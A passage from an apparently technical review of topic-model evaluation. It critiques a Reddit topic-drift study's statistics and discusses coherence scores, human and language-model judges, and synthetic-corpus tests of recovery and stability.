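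K-means can also draw poor boundaries even with the right number of clusters, because it works best on round ones. UMAP's documentation has an example with images of handwritten digits. K-means, set to find ten clusters, scored 0.37 for agreement with the true digits, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. HDBSCAN scored 0.92 after UMAP had reduced the images to two dimensions. Digits are tidier than comments, so the gap may be smaller on Reddit. Morse and colleagues kept k-means because running UMAP on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation.

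The last step deals only with the 204 × 50 = 10,200 cluster centres, few enough for UMAP to be practical. UMAP reduced their dimensions, and HDBSCAN put those that lay close together into 1,005 groups. Within each group, the centres in date order form a path through the 384-dimensional space, and drift is movement along that path.

1,005 groups is a surprisingly high number. If the 50 topics of a typical month had lasted for the whole period, there would be 50 groups of 204 centres each, but the actual groups contain about 10 centres on average. Some subjects do come and go, but UMAP can also create "false tears", as its documentation calls them, which split a cluster more finely than the data warrant. Either way, the grouping limits how much drift can be measured. If discussion of a subject changes abruptly from one month to the next, its new centres may lie too far from the old ones and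 form a separate group. The study would then show two stable topics and no drift, whereas the classic dynamic topic model would spread the change over several months.

### The topics that moved most

Morse and colleagues ranked the groups by total displacement, the straight-line distance from a group's first centre to its last:

δ = |c(T) − c(1)|

Here c(1) is the first centre and c(T) the last. Each group also has a statistic Λ and a p-value from a test for directional drift. The p-value is the probability of a Λ at least this large if the topic had moved only at random, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

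| Group's top keyword | Displacement δ | Λ | p-value | Passes at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conspiracy | 0.387 | 0.277 | 0.285 | no |
| oil | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.295 | no |
| scientific | 0.354 | 8.656 | 0.003 | yes |
| government | 0.353 | 2.776 | 0.004 | yes |
| republican | 0.351 | 2.525 | 0.119 | no |
| delicious | 0.054 | 0.551 | 0.339 | no |
| games | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.903 | no |
| team | 0.044 | 0.113 | 0.942 | no |
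| music | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.897 | no |
| woman | 0.032 | 0.142 | 0.901 | no |

The top five topics moved roughly ten times as far as the bottom four. "Conspiracy" moved almost 0.4, the maximum distance at which Morse and colleagues treated two topics as related.

By the paper's own test, however, only "scientific" and "government" drifted in a direction. "Conspiracy" moved the furthest of the ten keywords, but its p-value is 0.285 and its Λ is lower than that of "delicious". "Republican", the most plainly partisan keyword in the table, also fails the test. Yet the paper's discussion describes contentious domains as having high Λ and low p, and its conclusion names politics, social identity and religion as areas of strong directional drift. "Government" fits that description. "Scientific" might too, if the comments are about vaccines or the climate, but we can't tell that from the keyword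 alone. "Woman", which presumably belongs under social identity, moved the least of the ten.

The table supports only the conclusion that several political topics ended far from where they began. For most of them, the test cannot distinguish this shift from random movement.

Morse and colleagues also looked at the distances between topics. Over the years, a group labelled "racism" moved closer to groups about the police, religion and women, and "streaming" moved closer to music, video and mobile phones. Both changes are plausible, since the first may reflect arguments about policing in the United States and the second the spread of music and video apps. But the test in the paper's appendix applies to the path of one group at a time, so it does not cover changes in the distance between two groups.

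### A shuffle that changes nothing

The test compares each path with a random walk, in which every step is independent of the others and has no preferred direction. This is the study's null model, a description of what the data would look like if no real change had taken place. Suppose a group has n steps, each from one centre to the next. Morse and colleagues assume that the steps come from a bell curve in many dimensions, with a mean μ and a covariance Σ, a table of how much the steps vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. If the topic has no direction, μ is zero. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the steps fit their observed mean m than a mean of zero:

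Λ = (n/2) × mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m

In one dimension, Λ is half the number of steps times the squared mean step, divided by the variance of the steps. A large Λ means that the average step is large compared with the scatter of the steps.

The mean step has a property that limits what the test can detect. When the steps are added up, every position between the first and the last cancels out, so

m = (c(T) − c(1)) / n

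A topic that moved far between 2010 and 2016 but returned to its starting point by 2022 would have a mean step of zero, because the positions in between affect only the covariance.

To get a p-value, Morse and colleagues describe shuffling the time order of a group's steps 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled Λ is at least as large as the original. But shuffling doesn't change the steps' mean or covariance, so Λ stays the same. For example, a topic that moves along a line through the positions 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4 has steps of 1, 2, −1 and 2. In any order, these steps have a mean of 1, a variance of 2 and a Λ of 1. Since every shuffled Λ equals the original, the p-value is 1 for this topic and for every other.

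The published p-values range from 0.003 to 0.942, so the shuffle described in the paper did not produce them. Rounding errors in the last decimal place could have broken the ties and produced p-values of any size, but those values would be unrelated to how far a topic moved. In the table, the five groups that moved most all have lower p-values than the five that moved least, a pattern that would occur by chance once in 252 times. More likely, the researchers' code rearranged something other than the order of the steps.

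The hypothesis that the test addresses depends on what it rearranged. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), writing about brain imaging in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, explain that the rearrangement must leave the probabilities of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. Two kinds of rearrangement would have given varied p-values here.

| Rearrangement | Effect on Λ | Meaning of a low p-value |
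|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | None | The p-value is always 1 |
| Order of the positions | New first and last positions, new steps | Position depends on date in some way, which includes aimless wandering |
| Signs of the steps | New mean | The steps tend to point the same way |

Randomly flipping the signs of the steps comes closest to what Morse and colleagues set out to test. If the steps have no preferred direction, a step to the left is as likely as an equal step to the right, so the program can reverse each step at random and count how often the path ends at least as far from the start as the real one. In the example, there are 16 ways to assign signs to steps of 1, 2, 1 and 2, and 6 of them end at least 4 away from the start, which gives a p-value of 0.375. Short paths cannot pass this test. Five steps have 32 possible sign patterns, and each has a mirror image with the same Λ,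 so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

Winkler and colleagues add that sign flipping requires independent, symmetrically distributed errors. A topic's steps are unlikely to be independent, because sampling and clustering add some noise to each centre. Noise in May's centre, for example, affects the step from April to May and the step from May to June in opposite directions. Another kind of dependence is known to cause false positives. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 204 of 210 studies had wrongly treated overlapping results as independent. In simulations of this mistake, two common tests gave false positives about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Dependence between a topic's steps has the opposite effect. Because the noise cancels from one step to the next, a stationary topic ends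 much closer to its start than a random walk with steps of the same size would. A sign-flipping test would almost never flag such a topic, but it could also miss slow drift hidden by the noise.

### Too many dimensions and too many groups

Even if rearranged correctly, the formula for Λ could not be applied to most of the groups. Before computing it, Morse and colleagues reduced the steps from 384 dimensions to 45. The formula inverts the covariance of the steps, which is possible only if they vary in all 45 dimensions. That takes at least 46 steps, and therefore 47 centres, in each group. The 1,005 groups share 10,200 centres, and each needs at least two to have a single step, so at most 182 groups can have 47 or more. For the other 823 or more, the covariance is singular and has no inverse.

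Software often gets around this with a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions in which the steps do not vary. But if a topic moved by exactly the same amount in the same direction every month, its steps would not vary at all, so its Λ would be zero, the same as for a topic that never moved. Using fewer dimensions, or estimating the covariance from the pooled steps of many groups, would avoid the problem.

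The published values of Λ are odd for the long groups too. When the covariance has an inverse, Λ for a random walk in 45 dimensions averages at least 22.5, half the number of dimensions, and a result must exceed about 31 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The largest value in the table is 8.656, for "scientific", with a p-value of 0.003. That p-value is unexplained whether the group is long enough for the formula to apply, in which case it moved less than a random walk typically would, or too short, in which case Λ has no proper value.

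The lowest values of Λ make more sense. If a topic stays in one place for all 204 months and each month's centre has independent noise, the formula gives about 45/(2 × 203) = 0.11. The values for "woman", "music", "team" and "games" lie between 0.05 and 0.15. The finding that some topics hardly moved therefore looks sounder than the finding that others moved in a direction.

Testing 1,005 groups at a threshold of 0.05 would also let about 50 pass by chance even if no topic had any direction, and about 4 would have a p-value of 0.004 or less. The top rows of the table are especially exposed to this because they were selected as the largest of 1,005 displacements, which favours groups whose displacement was large partly by chance. The usual strict correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.00005. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest value above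 zero is 0.0001, so a group could meet that standard only if no shuffle matched it. A less strict correction would limit the expected share of false discoveries among the groups that pass, but it would need the p-values of all 1,005.

### Twenty copies of the same month

Morse and colleagues checked whether their method finds drift when there is none. They took one month from the middle of the period and drew 20 random samples from it with replacement, so some comments appeared more than once and others not at all. They then treated the samples as 20 successive months. Any movement between them had to come from sampling and clustering, because the samples all came from the same month.

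When k-means started from the same points each time, the method recovered exactly 50 groups, and none had a p-value below 0.05. After about 2015, some months had so many comments that the researchers had to process them in batches of a million, so they repeated the check with batches and different starting points. This time the method recovered 49 groups and left out about 7% of the data as outliers. Four groups had p-values below 0.05, but none had a p-value below 0.01.

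This is good evidence that the clusters are stable and that the alignment step can recognise the same topic when nothing has changed. The 1,005 groups in the real data are therefore less likely to result from random variation in k-means, although the check involves only 20 windows from a single month. Real months differ in their users, events and slang, which makes alignment difficult.

The four low p-values suggest that the code shuffled positions rather than flipping signs. In a test that suits the data, chance alone should put two or three of 49 groups below 0.05, and four is well within the normal range. Shuffling positions would suit these samples because they have no true order. Flipping signs would have given almost no low p-values, because the noise cancels from step to step. If the code did shuffle positions, the results for "scientific" and "government" mean that their centres were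 not scattered at random over time. A random walk would usually pass such a test too, so the results do not show that the topics moved in a consistent direction.

A more demanding check would add a known drift to the resampled months, for example by gradually replacing comments about one subject with comments about another, and measure how often the test detects it. Without this check, a p-value of 0.285 for "conspiracy" could mean that the topic wandered with no consistent direction, or that it drifted in one direction and the test was too weak to detect it.

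### A subject too small for its own cluster

The study covers little of the recent discussion of AI. Its corpus ends in December 2022, so it contains one full month of comments from after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Extending the corpus would require data that Reddit has since made harder to obtain.

Even with later data, 50 clusters would be too few to separate AI from other subjects. An average month in the corpus has about 62 million comments, so an average cluster has about 1.2 million, or 2%. Suppose that 0.1% of a month's comments (62,000) are about AI and share a 2% cluster with the rest of computing, with their centre a distance D from that of the other comments. Giving AI its own cluster would reduce the average squared distance between comments and their cluster centres, which k-means is designed to minimise, by 0.00095 × D². Splitting another 2% cluster into equal halves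 with centres a distance d apart would reduce it by 0.005 × d², which is the larger reduction whenever d is more than 0.44 times D. A large cluster with two mildly different halves would therefore be split before a small but quite distinct subject got its own cluster.

AI would then show up only as movement of the larger cluster, so a change in AI's share of the comments would look like topic drift in that cluster. If comments about AI grow from 5% to 15% of a computing cluster and lie 0.6 away from the rest, the cluster's centre moves by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, further than any of the bottom five groups in the table moved. This could happen even if nobody changed how they write about AI or anything else in the cluster.

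The same arithmetic applies to the topics that Morse and colleagues did measure. A "government" cluster can move because people talk about government differently, or because more of its comments come from one country, one election or automated accounts. Morse and colleagues kept nearly all comments, and they note that automated and low-quality content grew substantially over the period. Comparing the mix of forums and accounts at the two ends of a path, and reading a few hundred comments from each end, would help to separate these causes.

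To track topics within AI discussion, a researcher could raise the number of clusters into the thousands, but there would be many more centres to align. It would be simpler to select the comments about AI first and cluster only those. The clusters could then separate topics such as jobs, chatbots and image generators instead of dividing up all of Reddit, but every trend would depend on how well the selection works in each year.

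## People and a language model judge 120 changing topics

Developers usually rank topic models by coherence, a measure of how well a topic's top words belong together, as in the tests of BERTopic and ANTM. These rankings are useful only if people also find the high-scoring topics clearer. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (Karakkaparambil James, 2026) tested whether they do for topics whose words change over time. Coherence agreed fairly well with human judgment for some combinations of model and corpus and not at all for others.

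### Computing coherence

The most common coherence score is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the probability that a stretch of text, often ten words long, contains the word x, and p(x, y) is the probability that it contains both words. Suppose "chatbot" occurs in 2% of stretches and "prompt" in 3%. If the words were unrelated, both would occur in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 of them. If the actual figure is 0.006, ten times as high, then

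NPMI = ln(0.006/0.0006) / −ln 0.006 = 2.303 / 5.116 ≈ 0.45

A pair scores 1 if the words only occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. A topic's coherence is typically the average score of all pairs of its top words, so a topic with ten top words has 45 pairs.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so programs add a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹², to the joint probability. Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, warn that researchers underestimate the effects of this constant. With a constant of 10⁻¹², two words with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 that never occur together score −0.73 instead of −1. Two rare words with probabilities of 0.0001 each score −0.33, so a topic made of rare words loses less when its words never occur together.

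The counts come from a reference corpus, which may be the corpus under study or a larger one such as Wikipedia. The same topic can score differently with a different reference corpus. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and found that nearly three quarters of those using coherence did not explicitly name the reference corpus.

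### Coherence from one period to the next

Scoring each period separately can miss serious errors. If a model swapped its topics on jobs and self-driving cars in 2020, each year's word lists would be just as coherent, but both trend lines would be wrong from 2020 on. *Dynamic Topic Modeling for Cross-Corpus Temporal Analysis* notes that yearly topic quality can stay stable even when the transitions between years are disrupted.

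Karakkaparambil James and colleagues proposed three scores for transitions in *Evaluating Dynamic Topic Models* (2024):

- Temporal topic coherence measures the NPMI of pairs that combine a top word from one period with a top word from the next.
- Temporal topic smoothness measures how many of a topic's top words carry over between neighbouring periods.
- Temporal topic quality multiplies coherence by smoothness and averages the result over time.

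A high smoothness score does not mean that a topic is accurate. A model that spreads new words backwards in time, like the one that put "covid" in a 2017 topic, makes its topics look smoother, while a topic that really changed overnight gets a low score.

Temporal coherence can also penalise a topic whose vocabulary changes while its subject stays the same. Karakkaparambil James gives the example of a topic with words like "desktop", "computer" and "software" in its early years and "smartphone", "app" and "cloud" later. Most readers would see one subject, consumer technology, but the two sets of words come largely from different years, so they have had few chances to occur together.

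Suppose half of the articles in a reference corpus are old and half are new. "Desktop" occurs in 4% of the old articles and 0.4% of the new ones, while "smartphone" occurs in none of the old articles and 4% of the new ones. In the new articles, the two words occur together five times as often as they would by chance.

| | New articles only | All articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "desktop" | 0.4% | 2.2% |
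| Contain "smartphone" | 4% | 2% |
| Contain both | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Would contain both if unrelated | 0.016% | 0.044% |
| NPMI | 0.23 | −0.01 |

The words are clearly related in the new articles, but the old articles make them look unrelated. This can easily happen in practice. James and colleagues, for example, scored each period's topics against all texts up to that date. The same problem would affect an AI topic that moved from neural networks to ChatGPT. A low score can't show whether such a topic kept its subject or switched to another, since in both cases the topic has pairs of words that rarely occur together.

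### When people disagree with the scores

Early developers judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted unseen text, using measures such as perplexity. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models that predicted better also produced clearer topics. They showed people a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick out "apple". When a topic is muddled, people can only guess, so the share who find the intruder measures how clear the topic is.

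Chang and colleagues fitted three models to *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, and had eight online workers do each task. The correlated topic model, a variant of LDA that lets topics occur together, usually predicted unseen text best, but people found its topics the least clear. In one LDA topic about politics, seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was among the model's top five words for the topic. The perplexity figures for dynamic topic models may therefore be a poor guide to whether readers can understand the topics.

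Later researchers adopted NPMI because it tracked human judgments of LDA and similar models. Hoyle and colleagues doubted that this still held for neural models. All 40 papers they reviewed claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically asked people to judge them. Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 workers judging each topic. Some workers looked for intruders, and others rated how related the words were on a scale from 1 to 3.

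The neural model D-VAE clearly scored best on NPMI. The workers found intruders more easily in its topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. With full-sized reference corpora, the correlation between NPMI and human judgments was between 0.27 and 0.48. Even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the differences it detected between sets of topics did not appear in the human judgments.

This is partly because NPMI favours specialised vocabulary and boilerplate. A *New York Times* topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "inc", "qtr" and "nyse", had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.6. A topic with "city", "mayor" and "governor" had an NPMI of just 0.09, but it had an average rating of 2.53 and every worker found the intruder. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a specialised field, where human judgments of Top2Vec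 topics did not follow coherence, although the annotators largely agreed with one another.

### Asking a language model instead

People are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried language models as judges. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT both tasks from the 2021 experiment, on the same topics. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.44 for NPMI and 0.65 for agreement among people.

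On the intruder task, ChatGPT was no better than NPMI at predicting which topics people would find clear. ChatGPT found 72% of the intruders and people found 71%, but they often succeeded on different topics, so the correlation between ChatGPT's results and people's was only 0.36, against 0.40 for NPMI.

Developers have begun to use language models to rank their own topic models. *S2WTM* (2025) used GPT-4 ratings in place of human judgments of interpretability and reported that its own model's topics scored highest, averaging 2.7 out of 3.

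### The 120 topics

ChatGPT and the workers had both judged topics whose words stayed fixed. Karakkaparambil James extended the comparison to changing topics from two models, the classic dynamic topic model and the continual model, which adjusts a shared set of topics for each period. Karakkaparambil James had helped develop the continual model and the temporal coherence score, so the comparison partly tested the researcher's own work.

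The topics included 20 from each model in each of three corpora. Annotators saw each topic's top words at three dates: 1987, 1997 and 2007 for *New York Times* articles; 2010, 2015 and 2020 for computer science articles; and 2012, 2018 and 2024 for preprint abstracts. Three people answered five questions about each topic on a five-point scale, giving 1,800 ratings. They rated the coherence of the words across consecutive dates, the smoothness of the change, the accuracy of two short descriptions (one of the topic's beginning theme and one of its ending theme), and the similarity of those themes. The main analysis uses only the 720 ratings of coherence and similarity.

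The language model GPT-5.5 received each topic's words and dates, along with the names of the corpus and the topic model. It described the topic's theme at two dates and rated the similarity of the two themes from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to distinguish real changes of meaning from changes of wording, and not to lower a topic's rating for new vocabulary if the subject remained similar.

Karakkaparambil James then compared temporal coherence with the human coherence ratings, and GPT-5.5's similarity scores with the human similarity ratings. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the topics in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

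| Model | Corpus | Temporal coherence and people | GPT-5.5 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual | *New York Times* | −0.256 | 0.609 |
| Continual | Computer science articles | 0.425 | 0.721 |
| Continual | Preprint abstracts | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Classic dynamic | *New York Times* | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| Classic dynamic | Computer science articles | 0.614 | −0.086 |
| Classic dynamic | Preprint abstracts | 0.007 | −0.190 |

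The two columns measure different things, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.5 judges coherence better than the word-based score does. Annotators' coherence ratings were never compared with any from GPT-5.5.

With only 20 topics per row, each correlation is uncertain. The −0.256 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2. By a rough calculation, if coherence agreed with people equally well in all six cases, chance would produce a spread this wide about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the agreement varies, but not enough to rank the cases.

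The negative value may arise because the continual model builds on D-VAE, the neural model whose topics NPMI overrated in 2021. If the continual model also found topics made of newspaper boilerplate, those topics would have low human ratings but high coherence, because the same abbreviations recur year after year. Reading the 20 word lists would show whether this happened.

The difference between the two models in the GPT-5.5 column is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 agreed with people on all three corpora for the continual model, but only on the *New York Times* for the classic one. It may still have judged the classic model's topics well. If nearly all of those topics kept the same subject, people and GPT-5.5 might both have rated almost every topic 4 or 5. Their rankings would then depend on tiny differences, and the correlation could be near zero even though the two rarely disagreed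 by more than a point. Average ratings and the typical gap between the judges would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only correlations.

It also doesn't report agreement among the three annotators. If they often disagreed, their averages would be noisy and even a perfect automatic score would correlate poorly with them.

### Topics whose wording changed little or much

In both models, topics whose words changed more tended to have lower temporal coherence, as the smartphone example suggests. To test whether these changes also affected agreement with people, Karakkaparambil James divided each set of 20 topics into seven with low change, seven with medium change and six with high change.

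Across all 120 topics, the correlation between GPT-5.5's judgments and people's was 0.479. It was 0.556 for topics with low change, 0.405 for medium and 0.294 for high. Karakkaparambil James suggests that topics with very different beginnings and endings may be ambiguous, so that neither people nor a language model can easily tell whether the topic developed or switched to another subject.

That may be so, but the decline is weak evidence. With 42 low-change and 36 high-change topics, a gap at least this large between the two correlations would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if the true agreement were the same in both groups. Pooling also complicates the comparison. The six separate correlations average 0.33, compared with 0.479 for the pooled topics, so some of the pooled agreement probably reflects differences between corpora or models rather than the ability to rank topics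 within them. The three categories contain exactly seven, seven and six topics in every set, so they appear to be relative to each set. A "high-change" topic from the classic model may therefore have changed less than a "low-change" topic from the continual one.

Temporal coherence was not consistently less reliable for topics whose words changed more. For the continual model on the *New York Times*, its correlation with people's judgments was lowest for low-change topics, at −0.786, compared with 0.516 for high-change topics. For the classic model, the correlation was highest for medium-change topics, at 0.873 on the *New York Times* and 0.898 on computer science articles.

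Each of these figures comes from only six or seven topics, so one unusual topic can change it a lot. Two comparisons, two models, three corpora and three categories make 36 correlations, of which about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The −0.786 (p = 0.036) could easily be one of them. The two highest are less likely to be due to chance. Karakkaparambil James advises caution about the results for each category and recommends reporting coherence, similarity and change in wording side by side instead of combining them into one score. That seems sensible, since a topic with low coherence but high similarity deserves a closer look before anyone discards it.

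### One judge and its instructions

The experiment used only one language model, GPT-5.5, and a different prompt might have given different results. The model's instructions allowed for changes in wording, which helps it recognise that smartphones continue the subject of desktop computers. But they might also encourage it to find a common theme in two loosely related lists.

Adding more language models might not reveal such a bias. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) examined themes that language models had extracted from text, and found that the language models judging those themes agreed more with one another than with people. They sometimes rated themes as completely aligned where people had noticed small mismatches.

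The human similarity ratings may not be fully independent of a language model either. Annotators compared "generated" descriptions of a topic's beginning and end, and the paper doesn't state what generated them. If GPT-5.5 wrote them, people and GPT-5.5 were rating the same summaries, and neither set of ratings would reflect details the summaries left out. Asking annotators to compare the word lists directly would avoid this.

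### Whether the posts belong to the topic

A clear word list doesn't show that the model has sorted the texts correctly. An annotator who saw only the words "jobs", "automation" and "skills" couldn't tell whether the topic's posts expressed worry about unemployment or advertised jobs for programmers.

In a second task, Chang and colleagues showed people the title and opening of a document with four topics, three that the model had assigned to it and one intruder. People's choices matched LDA's topics well for a Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. Stammbach and colleagues later found that ChatGPT's ratings of word lists did not help to identify the models that grouped documents correctly. Using ChatGPT to label the documents themselves worked better. Models that put documents with matching labels in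 the same topic also came closer to the categories that people had assigned.

In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) built a fuller test in which annotators read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, named their common category, and then judged how well seven other documents fitted it. LDA's assignments agreed best with people's judgments and BERTopic's agreed worst, with negative correlations for several BERTopic topics. NPMI had practically no positive relationship with the human rankings of topics, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.01.

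The test covered only eight topics per model in each of two corpora, Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. These texts are longer and tidier than social media posts, so BERTopic may do better on tweets. But its poor results matter for studies that use it to track discussion of AI, because their topic shares depend directly on which posts the model puts in each cluster.

The best language models in ProxAnn were about as reliable as a single human annotator. They are useful for checking many topics cheaply, but using only one judge can't show where readers disagree, which is often the clearest sign of a muddled topic.

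None of the 120 topics in the 2026 experiment came from social media, and their dates were five to ten years apart, so a study of monthly posts about AI would need its own check. To adapt the ProxAnn procedure, several readers could name a topic's category from posts in the first few months, then judge how well posts from later months fit it, without seeing the dates. If later posts fit less well, the topic's line on the chart no longer measures the subject in its label, even if the topic's words are still coherent.

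## Testing models on texts whose topics are known

Readers can judge whether a topic makes sense to them, but nobody knows which topics a perfect model would find in a million real posts. Researchers can instead choose a set of topics, generate artificial texts from them, and measure recovery, the degree to which a model finds those topics. Stability is the degree to which repeated runs of a model agree. LDA and BERTopic both use random numbers, so two runs on the same posts can produce different topics. High stability does not guarantee high recovery, although analysts often take agreement between runs as a sign that the topics are real. A model set to find five topics in texts generated from ten has to merge some of them, and it may merge the same ones every time.

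### Repeatable but wrong

Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, measured both properties on the same texts. They generated 50 corpora from the same ten topics, each with 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words. They fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times for every topic count from 5 to 20, using a different seed (the number that starts the sequence of random numbers) each time. They repeated this procedure for five kinds of topic, with 40,000 fits for each kind. In the easiest kind, the topics shared no words and all of a topic's words were equally probable. Two kinds spread a topic's probability over neighbouring words in a bell curve, one narrow and one wide. The last two used the Dirichlet distribution, which LDA assumes.

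The documents were easier to sort by topic than real text usually is. With the settings Magsarjav and colleagues chose, two words from the same document come from the same topic about 92% of the time.

They compared topics with three scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two top-ten lists share by the number of different words in both. Lists with eight words in common score 8/12, or 0.67.
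- Rank-biased overlap also takes order into account. It measures the overlap of the first words, the first two, the first three and so on, and gives each step 10% less weight than the one before.
- Jensen-Shannon similarity compares the probabilities of all words, not only the top ten.

If P and Q are the two topics and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon score is

similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)), where D(P, M) = Σ P(w) × log₂(P(w)/M(w))

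For each corpus, they combined the mean and variance of the scores into a single number, which they call Instability:

Instability = √((1 − mean)² + variance²)

In practice, Instability is 1 minus the average similarity, because the variance hardly changes it. For example, scores with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a variance of 0.01, which raises Instability from 0.3 to 0.3002.

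With the correct number of topics, LDA's results generally matched its own earlier results more closely than they matched the true topics. Jensen-Shannon similarity showed this gap for all five kinds of topic. The two top-word scores showed it for both Dirichlet kinds and the wide bell curve, but the gap was smaller or almost absent for the narrow bell curve. For topics with separate vocabularies, LDA matched the true top words at least about as well as it matched those from its earlier results.

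Some of the gap comes from chance variation in the corpus rather than from LDA finding the wrong topics. All 50 fits of a corpus use the same texts, so this variation affects them all. A topic has about 20,000 words in each corpus, so a word with a probability of 0.001 should occur about 20 times. If it occurs 28 times, every fit will overestimate its probability, and the fits will agree with one another while missing the true value. Comparing fits from different corpora, which have the same topics but different chance variation, would show how much of the gap this explains.

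The exception is puzzling because the paper says the vocabulary had 1,000 words, which gives each separate topic 100 equally probable ones. Its "top ten" would then be an arbitrary ten of those 100, and a fitted topic would share only one of them on average. Near-perfect agreement makes sense if each topic had ten words, as in the 100-word vocabulary the paper uses as an illustration. A vocabulary of that size would also explain why the wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of ten words, gave the least stable topics. Its curves would overlap heavily if their centres were ten words apart, but hardly at all if they were 100 words apart. With either vocabulary, equally probable words have no true order, so the paper can't be right that LDA recovered it.

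Magsarjav and colleagues also checked which measures indicated the correct number of topics. Instability between runs usually dipped or levelled off near ten. Coherence peaked at ten for the topics with separate vocabularies, but generally favoured fewer for the other kinds. They explain that a model with fewer topics combines related words into broad groups. For example, a topic about plagiarism detectors and another about exams might both often use "student", "essay" and "grade". A model with too few topics can merge them and put the shared words at the top of the list. Because those words often occur together, the merged topic gets a high coherence score, which doesn't penalise the lost distinction. Merging topics with separate vocabularies doesn't raise the score in this way, because their words rarely occur in the same document.

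Coherence can also overestimate the number of topics. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of over 18,000 messages from 20 discussion groups, coherence was highest for models with more than 20 topics. Instability was lowest near 20 topics when measured by either top-word score, but when measured by Jensen-Shannon similarity it was lowest at 13, the smallest number tested.

Sometimes topics are too weak for any of the usual methods to detect. In *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora*, Shi, Gerlach and colleagues (2019) generated 100-word texts, each with one of ten topics as its main topic, and varied how many of the words came from that topic's vocabulary. None of the four algorithms they tested recovered anything when that number was below about 18, compared with the ten expected by chance. LDA still returns topics for such texts, because it always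 returns as many as the analyst requests.

### What stability scores leave out

In 2022, Hoyle and colleagues examined 35 papers that introduced neural topic models and found that none compared models on stability. For each of 16 combinations of corpus, vocabulary size and topic count, they then ran LDA and four neural models ten times with different settings. LDA returned the same words far more consistently than the neural models did. With 50 topics on Wikipedia articles and the larger vocabulary, the average distance between matched topics was 0.32 for LDA and 0.43 to 0.63 for the neural models, where 0 means identical word rankings.

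D-VAE was the least stable model in that comparison, at 0.63, but its topics matched the categories people had given the articles almost as well as LDA's did. D-VAE scored 0.30 and LDA 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A year earlier, Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021), in *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, had found no correlation between a model's stability and the number of reference topics it covered. Their best models covered 64% of the reference topics in news and 44% in biology, although all of those reference topics came from the output of earlier topic models.

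*Reliability of Topic Modeling* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) shows that the usual stability score can miss differences between runs that matter for charting topics over time. The score counts how many topics have similar top words in different runs, but ignores the topic proportions within texts. In a toy test with two topics and 10,000 texts, nine of ten runs assigned each text almost entirely to one topic, while the tenth split every text about equally between the two. The score was still a perfect 1. A chart of topic shares from the tenth run would be flat at about 50%, whatever people wrote about.

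Schroeder and Wood-Doughty recommend McDonald's omega, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Here, each run takes the place of a question:

omega = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances)

A run's loading measures how closely it follows what the runs have in common. Over 100 runs on texts generated from 200 topics, omega was 0.69 for LDA with 20 or 50 topics and 0.57 with 100 topics. On 5,223 complaints about cryptocurrency companies, omega fell from 0.92 with 20 topics to 0.75 with 100. When the 100-topic models were used to predict which complaints got a timely response, the weight of the word "transfer" ranged from −82 to 50 depending on the seed.

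Omega describes all the runs taken together, so it can be high even when single runs agree poorly. In the simplest case, 100 runs that correlate at only 0.1 with one another have an omega of 0.92, and a value above 0.9 counts as excellent for a questionnaire. An analyst who publishes a single run needs to know how well single runs agree, and omega can greatly overstate that agreement.

### When a topic splits, merges or ends

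Some simulations include dates. *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Linear Topic Models* (2015) uses a simulated corpus of about 1,000 documents per period in which topic shares follow known trends, so readers can compare the estimated trends with the true ones. But such tests can make models look more accurate than they are. For example, the simulations in *Dynamic Topic Modeling with a Higher-Order Hypergraphical Representation* supply the true number of topics, which analysts of real posts don't know.

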